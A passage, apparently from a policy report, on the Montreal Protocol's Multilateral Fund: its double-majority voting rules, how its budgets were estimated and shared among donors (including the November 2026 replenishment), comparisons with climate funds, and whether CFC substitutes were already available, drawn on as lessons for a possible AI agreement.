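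That episode shows how far the parties will go to avoid voting. In November 2025 the eastern European countries could not agree on their nominee for the Implementation Committee, which examines possible breaches of the treaty, because they disputed whether Central Asian states belonged to their group. The parties postponed the choice for eight months and called an extraordinary meeting, then delayed its start by almost an hour so talks could continue. The group finally settled on Azerbaijan. Uzbekistan had put itself forward as an alternative but gave way, and the parties approved the new members by acclamation.

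A voting rule can affect decisions even when delegates reach them by consensus. *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank* (Jakobeit, 2004), a paper for the German development ministry, describes how this happens, drawing on work by the political economist Ngaire Woods. Delegates keep a rough count of how a vote would go as they listen to the discussion, and use it to judge what they can hold out for.

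Suppose the committee has to set a price limit for a new kind of factory conversion. Donors want to pay at most $9 a kilogram, and Article 5 members want $15. If votes were weighted by contributions, donors could impose $9, and Article 5 members would gain little by refusing a consensus close to that figure. If every country in the treaty had one vote, Article 5 members could push the limit towards $15. Under the committee's rule, neither group can win a vote alone, so until they agree there is no limit and no conversions go ahead. Each side compares the latest offer with what it would lose by waiting, and the limit will probably end up closer to the figure wanted by the side that can wait longer.

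The possibility of a vote also restrains a lone objector, because a government that holds out against thirteen others knows they could outvote it. The American member of the Green Climate Fund's board faced no such risk in 2018. However, the rule cannot speed up agreement when the two groups disagree, and the committee's eight years of work on its HFC guidelines suggest how long such disagreements can last.

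Equal votes do not guarantee equal influence either. Staff of the Global Environment Facility and the World Bank told Jakobeit that developing countries' influence in the Facility's council depended heavily on technical expertise and preparation, which some members lacked. The Multilateral Fund partly addresses this problem by paying the travel and subsistence costs of Article 5 delegates, but these payments don't give them engineers at home to review the proposals.

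### The dispute over control in 1990

Before the London meeting, governments disagreed about who should control the new money. Developed countries preferred the World Bank's system, in which voting power depends largely on a member's financial stake. Each member of the Bank has 250 basic votes and one more for each share it holds. By Jakobeit's count in 2004, 35 high-income countries held about 60 per cent of the votes, and the United States held 16.4 per cent. Most ordinary decisions needed only a simple majority, so rich countries could pass them without any borrower's support.

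Developing countries wanted each country to have one vote, as in most United Nations bodies. Donors had good reason to worry that, without a further condition, recipients could set the budget and leave donors to pay for it. More than 132 countries have received grants from the Fund, and 132 votes would now be enough for a two-thirds majority of the parties.

The compromise gave developing countries a separate fund under the treaty, paid for by developed countries, with half the seats on its committee. Donors got the other half and the power to block any spending. Article 10 applies the double majority to the parties' decisions on the Fund, so donors can also block a budget they consider too large. The committee nominates the head of the Fund's secretariat, who reports to it rather than to the World Bank. The World Bank became one of the implementing agencies, which attend committee meetings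 as non-voting observers.

The committee soon showed that the agencies would not run the Fund. At its third meeting, in 1991, it rejected all their work programmes as confusing and overlapping, according to *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000). Jakobeit concluded that the fears both sides had voiced before the Fund existed proved largely irrelevant once it was working. His paper argued for introducing double-majority voting at the World Bank, so he had a reason to present the experience favourably, but the absence of votes supports his conclusion.

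The compromise depended on everyone knowing which group a country belonged to. Article 5 already supplied a test for this, but an AI agreement would need its own.

### The same rule for tighter controls

The parties adopted a similar rule in London for changing the treaty's timetable. They can make an "adjustment" to bring forward the deadline for a chemical the Protocol already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, an adjustment needs the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the Article 5 countries and a majority of the others. It binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after formal notification.

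Under the original 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority had to include countries accounting for at least half of all consumption of the controlled substances. The biggest users, nearly all of them rich, could together block a change, but developing countries as a group could not. The double majority removed the consumption requirement and gave the Article 5 countries a collective veto.

This rule matters more than the committee's in one respect, because it can legally bind governments to a faster phase-out that they opposed. DeSombre thought it astonishing that scholars had written so little about it. Most treaties either let members opt out of new rules or wait for each country to ratify them. The Protocol requires ratification for amendments, which are needed to add new chemicals. The Kigali Amendment on HFCs still had only 173 ratifications in July 2026, almost ten years after its adoption.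 By contrast, the parties used adjustments to rapidly tighten developed countries' CFC limits in 1990 and 1992.

The two double majorities also let each group bargain with its votes. Donors that wanted faster cuts in developing countries needed most of those countries to agree, and developing countries that wanted a larger budget needed most donors to agree. A government could reasonably make its support for faster cuts depend on progress on the budget, or the reverse.

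### The test of the Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) began as a pilot in 1991 with the World Bank in charge. Developing countries and environmental groups objected to the Bank's dominance. The biodiversity and climate conventions, signed in 1992, accepted the GEF as their funding channel only provisionally and required reform before its role could become permanent. Governments restructured the GEF in 1994 and replaced the Bank's weighted voting, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025) recounts.

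The new arrangement borrowed loosely from the Multilateral Fund. The GEF's council has 32 members: 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It too seeks consensus first. Under the rules of procedure reissued by the GEF (2024), a decision put to a formal vote needs the support of both 60 per cent of the participating countries and countries that have supplied 60 per cent of the money. Countries that have given just over 40 per cent of the total can therefore block a decision, as can just over 40 per cent of the participants.

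On paper, the GEF's rule gives a donor a stronger reason to pay than the Multilateral Fund's does. The GEF counts the money a country has contributed since the beginning and ignores unpaid pledges, so a donor that stops paying slowly loses voting power. A country that had given $2 billion of a $20 billion total would hold 10 per cent of the contribution vote. If it then stopped while the others gave another $4 billion, it would still hold 8.3 per cent. A donor's vote in the Multilateral Fund's committee does not depend on payment, and the United States held a seat there in 2025, the year it stopped paying.

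The GEF's council does not seem to use its voting rule either. It had never voted by the time Jakobeit wrote, and *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)*, a page by the GEF's evaluation office (GEF IEO), describes all the council's decisions as consensual. Voting would also be slow, because a member must normally circulate a written motion at one meeting and wait for the next, and regular meetings take place only twice a year.

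Despite these similarities, some large donors have paid the GEF late. In GAO's 2002 comparison, the United States also fell much further short of its pledges under the climate convention, whose financial mechanism was the GEF, than under the Montreal Protocol. The comparison covers only one donor and one of the treaties the GEF serves, so we can't use it to judge which fund had the better overall payment record. But it shows that a major donor fell well behind on climate money while a double-majority rule protected its interests.

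Donors also pledge large sums to funds that don't share power equally. The International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's arm for the poorest countries, gives more votes to members that contribute more. The UNFCCC put IDA's pledged funding for 2011 to 2014 at $49.3 billion, about 21 times the $2.34 billion pledged to the Multilateral Fund for 1991 to 2009. If control encourages donors to give, IDA's weighted voting offers them more of it than the Fund's equal seats do.

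The Multilateral Fund's own history is even stronger evidence against the idea that the voting rule secured payment. The rule was the same when Russia paid nothing in the 1990s, when most Western donors paid nearly everything they owed, and when the United States stopped paying in 2025. It probably helped persuade developing countries to join and donors to fund a body they did not control. It also meant that recipients could not outvote the donors as a group, so no donor could use that as a reason to withhold its share. But national governments and legislatures decide each year whether to send the money, and a country can stop paying without winning a vote in Montreal.

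## How small the bill was, and how it was set and shared

A contribution that a legislature must approve every year is easier to defend if it is small. Between 1991 and 2026, donors together agreed to give the Multilateral Fund an average of $145 million a year in new money. They may have paid simply because it cost them so little.

### How experts estimate the cost

Every three years the parties ask TEAP how much money Article 5 countries will need to meet their next deadlines. For 2027 to 2029, the parties wanted an estimate that was independent of the Fund's business plan and used prices from past projects as well as the committee's price limits. TEAP set up a task force of 18 people from donor and Article 5 countries, with one chair from Brazil and one from the United States. The task force consulted committee members and agencies, met the Fund's secretariat in Montreal and published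 its first estimate in May 2026.

The task force works out how many kilograms of a chemical each country must eliminate by the next deadline and multiplies that by a cost per kilogram. It then adds costs that depend less on tonnage, such as preparing projects and verifying results. The resulting totals appear in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026).

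| Cost for 2027–2029 ($ million) | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ending HCFC use | 451 | 573 |
| Cutting HFC use | 702 | 1,053 |
| National ozone offices, secretariat and agencies' basic costs | 129 | 129 |
| Total | 1,282 | 1,755 |

The two totals are $473 million apart. About $122 million of the gap comes from the price of HCFC conversions, because past projects cost less than the committee's limits. Another $83 million depends on whether the higher limits for small firms apply. The remaining $268 million comes from timing. The task force drew up a faster and a slower schedule for funding HFC cuts, and both total between $2.3 billion and $2.5 billion over the nine years to 2035, so the low estimate partly defers spending to later years.

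The task force raised its estimate by assuming that the 19 Article 5 countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would all ratify it by 2029. When Japan questioned this assumption in July 2026, the panel conceded that it was optimistic. The task force also lowered the estimate by deducting 15 per cent from manufacturing costs for foreign ownership and leaving out the cost of project management units. Reversing those two choices would raise the total by about 15 per cent.

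### Why the claim has a limit

Governments could argue about such assumptions for months, but the sum in dispute had a ceiling. Suppose a country has to eliminate 500 tonnes of the HFCs that its foam makers use. At the committee's limit of $9 a kilogram, it can claim at most $4.5 million for the conversions. To get $20 million, its delegates would have to show that the treaty requires a larger cut or that the limit is far too low. The Fund covers only incremental cost, so they can't ask it to pay for a new foam industry.

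The deadlines also end countries' claims for each group of chemicals. Once a country has an agreement to phase out HCFCs completely, it has no HCFC consumption left to request money for. Most Article 5 countries have reached that point, so the panel expected the cost of HCFC work to fall from at least $451 million in 2027–2029 to less than $100 million in 2030–2032. Donors could see roughly when they would finish paying for each group, although the parties later added another, HFCs.

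The ceiling can still be too high because the panel, as the parties had instructed, measured HFC cuts from each country's treaty baseline, not its actual consumption. The estimate would therefore include a cut of a tenth of the baseline even for a country already well below it. Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United States asked in July 2026 for estimates based on actual consumption, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026).

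### How donors share the bill

The parties base donors' shares on the scale that the United Nations uses for its members' dues, which rests on capacity to pay. This avoids a separate quarrel over shares. They remove the Article 5 countries and raise the remaining shares to total 100 per cent, except that no donor's share may exceed 22 per cent. The United States was already at 22 per cent, so the other donors made up the difference. For 2024 to 2026, each of them owed about 1.69 times its United Nations percentage. Japan's share, for example, was 8.0 per cent at the United Nations and 13.6 per cent at the Fund. China, the second-largest contributor to the United Nations budget, owed the Fund nothing because it is an Article 5 country.

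The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* lists what each of the 49 donors owed, down to the Holy See's $2,968 a year. The table compares the five largest contributions with those countries' total foreign aid in 2024, using rounded figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| Donor country | Share of the bill | Contribution per year ($ million) | Foreign aid in 2024 ($ billion) | Contribution as share of aid |
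|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | 38.5 | 63 | 0.06% |
| Japan | 13.6% | 23.8 | 17 | 0.14% |
| Germany | 10.4% | 18.1 | 32 | 0.06% |
| United Kingdom | 7.4% | 13.0 | 18 | 0.07% |
| France | 7.3% | 12.8 | 15 | 0.08% |

These five owed 61 per cent of the total, but the cost was negligible for each of them. The United States government spent about $6.75 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year, so its annual contribution equalled roughly three minutes of federal spending. Germany's contribution was about €35 of every €1 million in its federal budget, and Japan's was about ¥29 of every ¥1 million in its main budget. The burden was heavier in the Fund's early years, but still light. The United States agreed to pay an average of $29 million a year from 1991 to 1996, about 0.3 per cent of its foreign aid at the time.

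Donors also know the exact sum in advance. Since 2000, those with fairly stable prices have been able to pay in their own currency at an exchange rate that the parties fix for each three-year budget period. Germany's annual bill for 2024 to 2026 was fixed at €16,753,614, so the Fund would bear the loss if the euro fell against the dollar. The parties adopted this arrangement partly to encourage prompt payment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026), a note for delegates to the meeting that set the latest budget.

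### The budgets from 1991 to 2029

A budget can grow without donors paying more, because it includes money left over from the previous period. The table shows new contributions separately. Adding up its last column would count some dollars twice.

| Period | New contributions ($ million) | Carry-over | Interest | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240.0 | – | – | 240.0 |
| 1994–1996 | 455.0 | 55.0 | – | 510.0 |
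| 1997–1999 | 466.0 | 74.0 | – | 540.0 |
| 2000–2002 | 440.0 | 35.7 | – | 475.7 |
| 2003–2005 | 474.0 | 76.0 | 23.0 | 573.0 |
| 2006–2008 | 400.4 | 59.6 | 10.0 | 470.0 |
| 2009–2011 | 400.0 | 73.9 | 16.1 | 490.0 |
| 2012–2014 | 400.0 | 34.9 | 15.1 | 450.0 |
| 2015–2017 | 437.5 | 64.0 | 6.0 | 507.5 |
| 2018–2020 | 500.0 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 540.0 |
| 2021–2023 | 475.0 | 65.0 | – | 540.0 |
| 2024–2026 | 525.6 | 428.7 | 10.7 | 965.0 |
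| 2027–2029 | 360.0 | 335.0 | – | 695.0 |

New contributions stayed between $400 million and $526 million in each of the eleven three-year periods from 1994–1996 to 2024–2026, so their real cost to donors fell with inflation. American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1995 and 2025, which made the new money for 2024–2026 worth little more than half of what donors had agreed for 1994–1996.

The budget for 2024 to 2026 looks like a break with that pattern. The panel had put the need at about $1 billion. IISD, the research institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, described that figure as roughly double any earlier budget. The *Replenishment Report* (2023) from IGSD, an environmental law group in Washington, treated it as the minimum for compliance. The parties then agreed on $965 million, the largest budget in the Fund's history and 79 per cent more than the one before.

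But only $525.6 million of the record $965 million budget was new money, an increase of 11 per cent. Almost all the rest was carried over from earlier periods. When the parties set the previous budget, they had put off using $246 million left over from 2018–2020 until after 2023. Donors could therefore meet a much larger claim while paying only slightly more. The parties also asked the Executive Committee to commit the full budget by the end of 2026 if possible, but $335 million was left to carry over again.

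### The cut of November 2026

That surplus dominated the talks on the next budget. After the July meeting, the panel slightly lowered its estimate for 2027 to 2029, to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Delegates in Kigali bargained into the early hours of Saturday 7 November and settled on $695 million, made up of $360 million in new contributions and $335 million in carry-over.

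The total is 57 per cent of the panel's lowest estimate, and the new money alone is 29 per cent. New contributions fall by nearly a third, from $175.2 million a year to $120 million, the lowest level since the Fund's first three years. The Fund may receive even less, because if the United States has a 22 per cent share and continues to pay nothing, the other donors will supply about $94 million a year.

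Donors could argue that they were correcting an earlier mistake. Australia and the United States said in July that the last budget had far exceeded what Article 5 countries needed, and New Zealand complained about the large sum left over. The United States also accused the panel of "costing out scenarios that are maximalist". The results so far give these complaints some support. Nearly all parties have met their first HFC targets, and HFC use in Article 5 countries began to fall in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). By October 2026 the committee had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries at a total cost of $174.5 million. The panel's estimate for HFC work over the next three years was at least four times that amount, although it also covered plans for countries that did not yet have one and a second round of deeper cuts.

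Among recipients, China, Indonesia, Lebanon and Türkiye had asked for a budget that matched the needs the panel identified, and Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, said everything else depended on an adequate and predictable budget. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that after the decision many delegates said the sum did not reflect real and growing needs. The Ozone Secretariat called the sum adequate, but an official body would be unlikely to say otherwise about a budget that all its members had just accepted.

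Going by the panel's May figures, a shortage would probably affect work on HFCs. Article 5 countries have to cut HCFC use by 97.5 per cent by 1 January 2030, so the HCFC work is hard to postpone. If that work costs $451 million and basic costs take another $129 million, the new budget leaves $115 million for HFCs, against an estimate of at least $702 million. Small countries could be affected most. Cuba and several Pacific islands pointed out in July that they have to train technicians and run an ozone office however little refrigerant they import.

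The donors' case is stronger for the past three years than for the next three. Much of the surplus may have come from delay, since the committee agreed its rules for HFC funding only in December 2024, a third of the way through the period. With the rules in place, countries can submit projects faster. The Fund can also spend the $335 million only once, so if nothing is left over in 2029, donors will have to almost double their new contributions to keep the budget at $695 million. The panel expects needs of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion for 2030 to 2032. But its figures depend on baselines that many countries are well below, so a budget under $1.23 billion does not necessarily mean that a country will miss a target.

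### A promise of $100 billion a year

If donors paid the Fund because the bill was small, they should have found a larger promise harder to keep. At the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, developed countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and they reached that amount two years late. By the OECD's count, they mobilised $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022.

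The sum was more than 500 times what the Fund asks for in a year. If donors had shared it according to the Fund's scale of contributions, the United States would have owed $22 billion a year, over a third of its foreign aid in 2024. No government can hide a payment of that size in a minor budget line. Germany had set a target of €6 billion a year for climate finance, more than 350 times its share of the ozone bill. *Multilateral climate funds* (Eckstein, 2026) reported that Germany missed the target in 2025. Other important donors were also making cuts.

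The climate promise differed from the Fund in more than size. Negotiators picked a round number without first working out what it would pay for. They gave no country a share of it, so nobody could show which government had failed to pay, and a government that contributed little could say that others should do more. They also did not define what counted towards the total. The official figure includes private investment that public money helped to attract, and it counts loans at their full value although borrowers have to repay them. Loans made up about two-thirds of the public part in 2022.

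### A promise of $300 million a year

The Adaptation Fund allows a better test, because it asked for sums that donors could easily afford. It pays for projects such as flood warnings and drought-resistant farming. A levy under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was meant to support it. The treaty let companies and governments buy credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries, and the fund received 2 per cent of those credits to sell. The price of a credit fell from more than €10 in 2010 to less than €1 by 2013, as supply exceeded demand.

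The Adaptation Fund then had to rely on donations. Donors pledged a record $356 million at the 2021 climate conference, and the fund set a target of $300 million a year from 2022. It missed that target, with pledges of around $190 million in 2023 and below $140 million in each of the next two years. Other adaptation funds did better. Together, the funds that concentrate on adaptation approved four times as much money in 2025 as in 2019, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), a project that tracks such funding.

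Affordability cannot explain that failure. Shared out on the Multilateral Fund's scale, $300 million would have cost the United States $66 million a year and Japan $41 million, more than they owed for ozone but still tiny compared with their aid budgets. The newer Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, meant to help countries after climate disasters, has had similar trouble. It had $817 million in pledges by early 2026, but new pledges in 2025 came from only four countries and totaled $16 million, less than Japan alone owed the Multilateral Fund that year.

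Unlike the Multilateral Fund, the Adaptation Fund does not bill Japan. Japan's government decides each year whether to give and how much, and can give nothing without falling into arrears. The purpose of the money is also less definite. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that adaptation in developing countries will cost more than $300 billion a year by 2035, about a thousand times the fund's $300 million target. A donor that pays its share of that target cannot expect to meet the whole need or even to know how much of it remains. By contrast, donors to the Multilateral Fund had to pay for the closure of a CFC plant only once.

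The Multilateral Fund's bill was small enough for donors to afford, and the Fund would probably have had far more trouble collecting tens of billions of dollars a year. But a small bill gave no government a reason to pay. Russia paid nothing in the early 1990s, when it struggled to find even a modest sum in dollars. The United States had no such difficulty in 2025, yet it stopped paying a bill equal to three minutes of its spending. Besides keeping the bill small, the calculation and the scale let each donor know what it owed and roughly what the money would achieve. The bill was affordable only because replacing a kilogram of CFC usually cost a few dollars, and that depended on what the chemical industry had to sell.

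## Whether substitute chemicals were already available

Replacing a kilogram of CFC could cost only a few dollars because substitutes existed. Whether they were already available in 1987 depends on whether "available" means that chemists knew of a suitable compound, that suppliers sold it by the tonne, or that firms in developing countries could get it on terms they could afford. For HFC-134a, the main replacement for the refrigerant CFC-12, the first and last of these were nearly thirty years apart. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, identified it as a replacement in 1976, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) reports that the first commercial plants opened in 1990 and that large-scale production in developing countries began only around 2005.

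### The state of substitutes, use by use

The treaty's expert panels surveyed the options before the Fund existed and again in its first year. Their chairs summarised the results in UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) and *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991). The table combines their findings with later developments in rich countries.

| Use | 1987 | 1990 | Mid-1990s | Cost of switching |
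|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | Hydrocarbon propellants and pump sprays on sale | The same, more widely used | CFCs left mainly in asthma inhalers | Often a saving |
| Cushions and packaging foam | Some alternatives on sale | Hydrocarbons and other gases replacing CFCs | Conversion largely complete | Often a saving |
| Insulating foam | HCFC-141b known but not fully tested | Foams made with less CFC | HCFC-141b on sale | Moderate |
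| Refrigeration and air conditioning | HCFC-22 and ammonia for some machines; HFC-134a only in laboratories | First HFC-134a plants | HFC-134a in new cars and refrigerators | Highest, especially for existing machines |
| Electronics cleaning | A few alternatives to CFC-113 | Water, alcohols and solder that needs no cleaning | CFC-113 largely replaced | Small, sometimes a saving |
| Fire-fighting | Nothing equal to halons | Less halon released in tests and training | Recycled halon; other gases for new buildings | Low in buildings; no replacement for aircraft engines |

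Aerosols were the easiest case. The United States had banned most CFC sprays by 1978, and manufacturers turned to pumps, roll-ons and hydrocarbon gases, which are cheap but flammable. Inhalers took much longer because patients breathe in the propellant, so each new product has to pass medical tests.

Foam makers use a gas to form bubbles. In a cushion the gas soon escapes, but in a refrigerator wall it stays in the bubbles and slows the flow of heat, so a substitute that insulates poorly raises the owner's electricity bill for years. UNEP thought in 1989 that foam makers could cut CFC use by 60 to 70 per cent by 1993 and almost end it by 1995, but only if the new HCFCs reached the market.

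Refrigeration and air conditioning accounted for a quarter of CFC use and posed the hardest problem. HFC-134a behaved much like CFC-12, did not burn and seemed to have low toxicity, but in 1987 nobody had begun the long-term exposure tests. It also does not mix with the mineral oil in older compressors, so chemists had to develop new lubricants. In 1988 an international panel organised by the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected new compounds to take five to ten years to reach the market, but DuPont and the British company ICI opened plants within two years. Car makers started using HFC-134a in 1991.

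Electronics firms had used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. No single product replaced it everywhere, but cleaning was such a small part of a computer's cost that a more expensive method hardly mattered. Halons were harder to replace because they put out fires without damaging equipment or suffocating people nearby. Owners could at least stop releasing them in fire drills, and world halon use in 1990 was below its 1986 level.

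Substitutes cost less than predicted. CFCs sold for about $1.50 a kilogram in the 1980s. DuPont and the EPA expected HFC-134a to cost three to five times as much, and ICI six to eight times. By 2015 it cost about $7, slightly more than double the old CFC price after adjusting for inflation. Many users also needed no new chemical. According to an early estimate that Seidel and colleagues cite, HCFCs and HFCs replaced only about 20 per cent of the CFCs that the world would otherwise have used by 1997. Recycling, leak repair and different products or processes accounted for the rest.

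### Did substitutes produce the treaty, or the treaty the substitutes?

In *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, the international relations scholar Adil Najam argues that governments could agree because the leading producers already had the expertise to switch to substitutes quickly and expected to gain from regulation. The economist Scott Barrett reached a similar conclusion from theory in 1994. In his model, a treaty can keep many members only if cutting pollution is cheap, and in that case countries would have made much of the cut without a treaty.

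The opposing view is that companies had ideas for substitutes but no reason to develop them. Several manufacturers began researching substitutes in the late 1970s and stopped around 1981. They expected the new compounds to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no government seemed likely to make customers buy them. The EPA's panel concluded in 1988 that the biggest barrier to selling alternatives had been the lack of worldwide controls on CFCs.

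*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023) was the first statistical test of the dispute. Eugenie Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, listed 14 HCFCs and HFCs that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She counted the American patents and the scientific articles that mentioned each one. Both counts were low and nearly flat before 1987 and rose steeply afterwards.

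Chemical research might have been growing anyway, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals, such as benzene, that have similar uses but no connection with ozone. She chose the 28 pollutants whose earlier trends were closest to those of the substitutes and subtracted their growth from the substitutes' growth. Before the treaty, an average substitute appeared in 5.4 new patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, that annual number rose by about 21 more than the comparison group's did, an increase of roughly 400 per cent. For articles, the increase was over 500 per cent.

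This method counts a patent once for each substitute it names, and many patents name several. Dugoua's second method counts every patent once and compares the total with a weighted mix of pollutants that had followed the same path up to 1985. It gives smaller increases, about 135 per cent for patents and 177 per cent for articles.

Dugoua found that patents on substitutes climbed gradually after September 1987. If companies had finished the research earlier and kept it secret until the treaty made it valuable, we would expect them to have rushed to file within months, before a competitor did. DuPont and another American producer, Allied, did file some influential patents within weeks, so they had probably done part of the work in advance. But 87 per cent of the firms that filed patents on substitutes after 1987 had never done so before. Public alarm about the ozone hole doesn't explain the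 rise well either, because patents also increased for substitutes that had only industrial uses.

Dugoua's *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* cannot separate the effect of signing the treaty from the effects of ratification, the tighter limits of 1990 and 1992, and the national laws that put them into force. Patents are also an imperfect measure of usable substitutes, and some of the most cited ones in the sample concern asthma drugs. Taken at face value, her larger estimate implies that the treaty regime was responsible for about four-fifths of the later patents, and her smaller one implies a little under three-fifths. A policy summary of the paper therefore overstates the result when it credits the treaty and what followed with almost all innovation on CFC substitutes.

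Each view describes a different part of the phase-out. In 1989 UNEP judged that the world could make the first 50 per cent cut in CFCs at little or no net cost. Negotiators had required that cut of developed countries two years earlier. A complete phase-out needed products that were not yet on sale. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely in London in 1990, the year the first HFC-134a plants opened. Dugoua argues that each binding step made companies innovate, which lowered the expected cost of the next step and made it easier to negotiate.

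Article 5 countries faced their first CFC limit in 1999. By then, firms in rich countries had used most of the substitutes for years and had paid for the research and the early mistakes. For the Fund's purposes, the substitutes largely existed, mainly because donors had already bound themselves to stop using CFCs. If an AI agreement had no substitute to offer at the start, its parties could not count on one emerging in the same way.

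### How the expert panels spread alternatives

Thousands of companies still had to learn what worked. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law and policy, gives the expert panels much of the credit for spreading that knowledge in his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). In his account, engineers from companies that made or used CFCs met on the panels, compared what they had tried and took the results back to their employers. Companies had a reason to send good people because they would soon have to solve the same problems themselves. Governments could trust the panels' reports because many of the people who wrote them worked in the industries that would have to change.

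In 1989, 110 experts from 22 countries wrote the technology report, in separate groups on refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and halons. Two years later, the panels had 240 experts from 38 countries. Parson, cited by Dugoua, points out that secrecy was difficult anyway, because suppliers had to test new solvents and refrigerants with the customers who would use them.

The panels' conclusions changed quickly. In 1989 they thought it feasible to cut CFC use by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000. By November 1991 world consumption was 40 per cent below its 1986 level, and the panels thought developed countries could virtually end use between 1993 and 1997. In 1992 the parties moved the deadline for those countries from 2000 to 1996. Lambert Kuijpers, who co-chaired TEAP, wrote in an editorial for UNEP that the panel had recommended only a few exemptions after 1996 to speed up conversion everywhere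 else.

This timing fits Parson's account, but companies were also responding to new laws and to each other's products. No comparable industry made the same change without panels. His argument is most convincing for electronics cleaning, where a firm had to choose among many methods. It explains less about HFC-134a, which required expensive plants and toxicity tests that advice could not replace.

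Developing countries had less access to this knowledge. UNEP concluded in 1991 that most barriers to an early phase-out in these countries were administrative and informational. Experts whose job was to supply information may have overestimated its importance, but the Fund's national ozone offices and training courses addressed a real gap.

### What a known replacement did for the Fund

Once a replacement was on sale, an engineer could list what a refrigerator factory needed to use it, such as new charging equipment, suitable compressors and leak detectors. The committee could compare the price with that of earlier conversions. The project was complete when the factory had stopped buying CFCs and the old equipment was gone. An inspector could check both, though less reliably where the old chemical still worked in the new equipment, as CFC-11 did for the Chinese foam makers.

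Waiting also saved the Fund money. As more producers entered the market, the price of HFC-134a fell below early forecasts. Output reached 50,000 tonnes a year by about 1994 and doubled in the next three years. A fund that tried to convert every developing country's factories in 1988 would have had to pay for chemicals that were scarce and still being tested.

The availability of substitutes therefore helps to explain why the Fund's money produced results, but it explains less about why donors contributed. The United States stopped contributing in 2025, even though companies had at least as many alternatives to sell as in 2024.

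### Patents and the terms of transfer

Indian companies could not always make the substitutes that were on sale in Europe. Several Indian CFC producers looked into licensing a process for making HFC-134a from a foreign chemical company. Seidel and colleagues report that the producers could pay an extremely high fee, accept a minority stake in a joint venture, or take a licence that restricted exports. The producers found none of these options acceptable. One Indian company did eventually produce HFC-134a.

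China instead built an HFC-134a plant in Xi'an with a capacity of 5,000 tonnes a year, using $17 million of the grant the Fund gave it to close its CFC plants. The company behind the plant had patented its own production process. The early patents covered ways of making HFC-134a, so a company with enough chemical expertise could invent a different one.

The Fund's rules allow it to pay for patents, designs and royalties, but it has seldom done so explicitly. Most of the technologies it financed were out of patent, or suppliers included the cost of the rights in their prices. The committee once found that funding requests for several projects in the same country included the same fee to the same supplier, and it told agencies to negotiate for groups of projects where they could. As of 2015, it had not bought rights for all Article 5 countries together.

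Seidel and colleagues conclude that patents had little effect on the phase-out. They had a reason to be reassuring, since they were writing in support of adding HFCs to the treaty, and fear of new patents was one of the objections. Andersen, a co-author, had also co-chaired the technology panel. The timing leaves room for doubt about their conclusion, because DuPont filed its first patent on an HFC-134a process in 1980 and production in Article 5 countries took off only after the first group of patents had expired. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the delay came from patents and how much from low demand.

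Even so, the terms probably harmed India's chemical producers more than its compliance. A refrigerator factory could buy HFC-134a on the world market without the right to make it. The Indian government had wanted more than the ability to buy substitutes, because a country that gave up its own CFC industry could end up importing refrigerant from the companies that had pressed for the change. The Fund paid India $82 million to close its CFC plants, but this did not give India an equal place in the market for substitutes.

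Newer patents may affect more firms because some cover the use of a chemical as well as its production. Honeywell, an American company, patented the use of HFO-1234yf, a refrigerant with very little effect on the climate, in car air conditioners, and other companies challenged the patent. In 2015 Daikin, a Japanese manufacturer, instead opened 93 patents on equipment using HFC-32 to all manufacturers. Complaints have continued, though. In July 2026 India told the other parties that intellectual property was making it harder for its inhaler makers to adopt new propellants, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

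### The test of methyl bromide and halon 1301

Methyl bromide and halons come under the same treaty as CFCs, with the same Fund and voting rules, so those features cannot explain why the results differed, but differences in the substitutes could.

Farmers inject methyl bromide into soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds. No single replacement kills all of these. A grower may need another fumigant, steam or grafted plants, depending on the crop, the soil and local pesticide rules. Developed countries had to stop using methyl bromide by 2005, but the treaty allowed exemptions for "critical uses" where growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. American growers, notably of strawberries and tomatoes, won exemptions for that first year equal to more than a third of the country's 1991 consumption, and some exemptions lasted until 2016. CFC users had far fewer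 exemptions after their deadline, mostly for inhalers.

Weak substitutes were only one cause. Growers were also well organised, and they could argue over the word "economically". But an exemption is easier to win when the alternative works on one farm and fails on the next.

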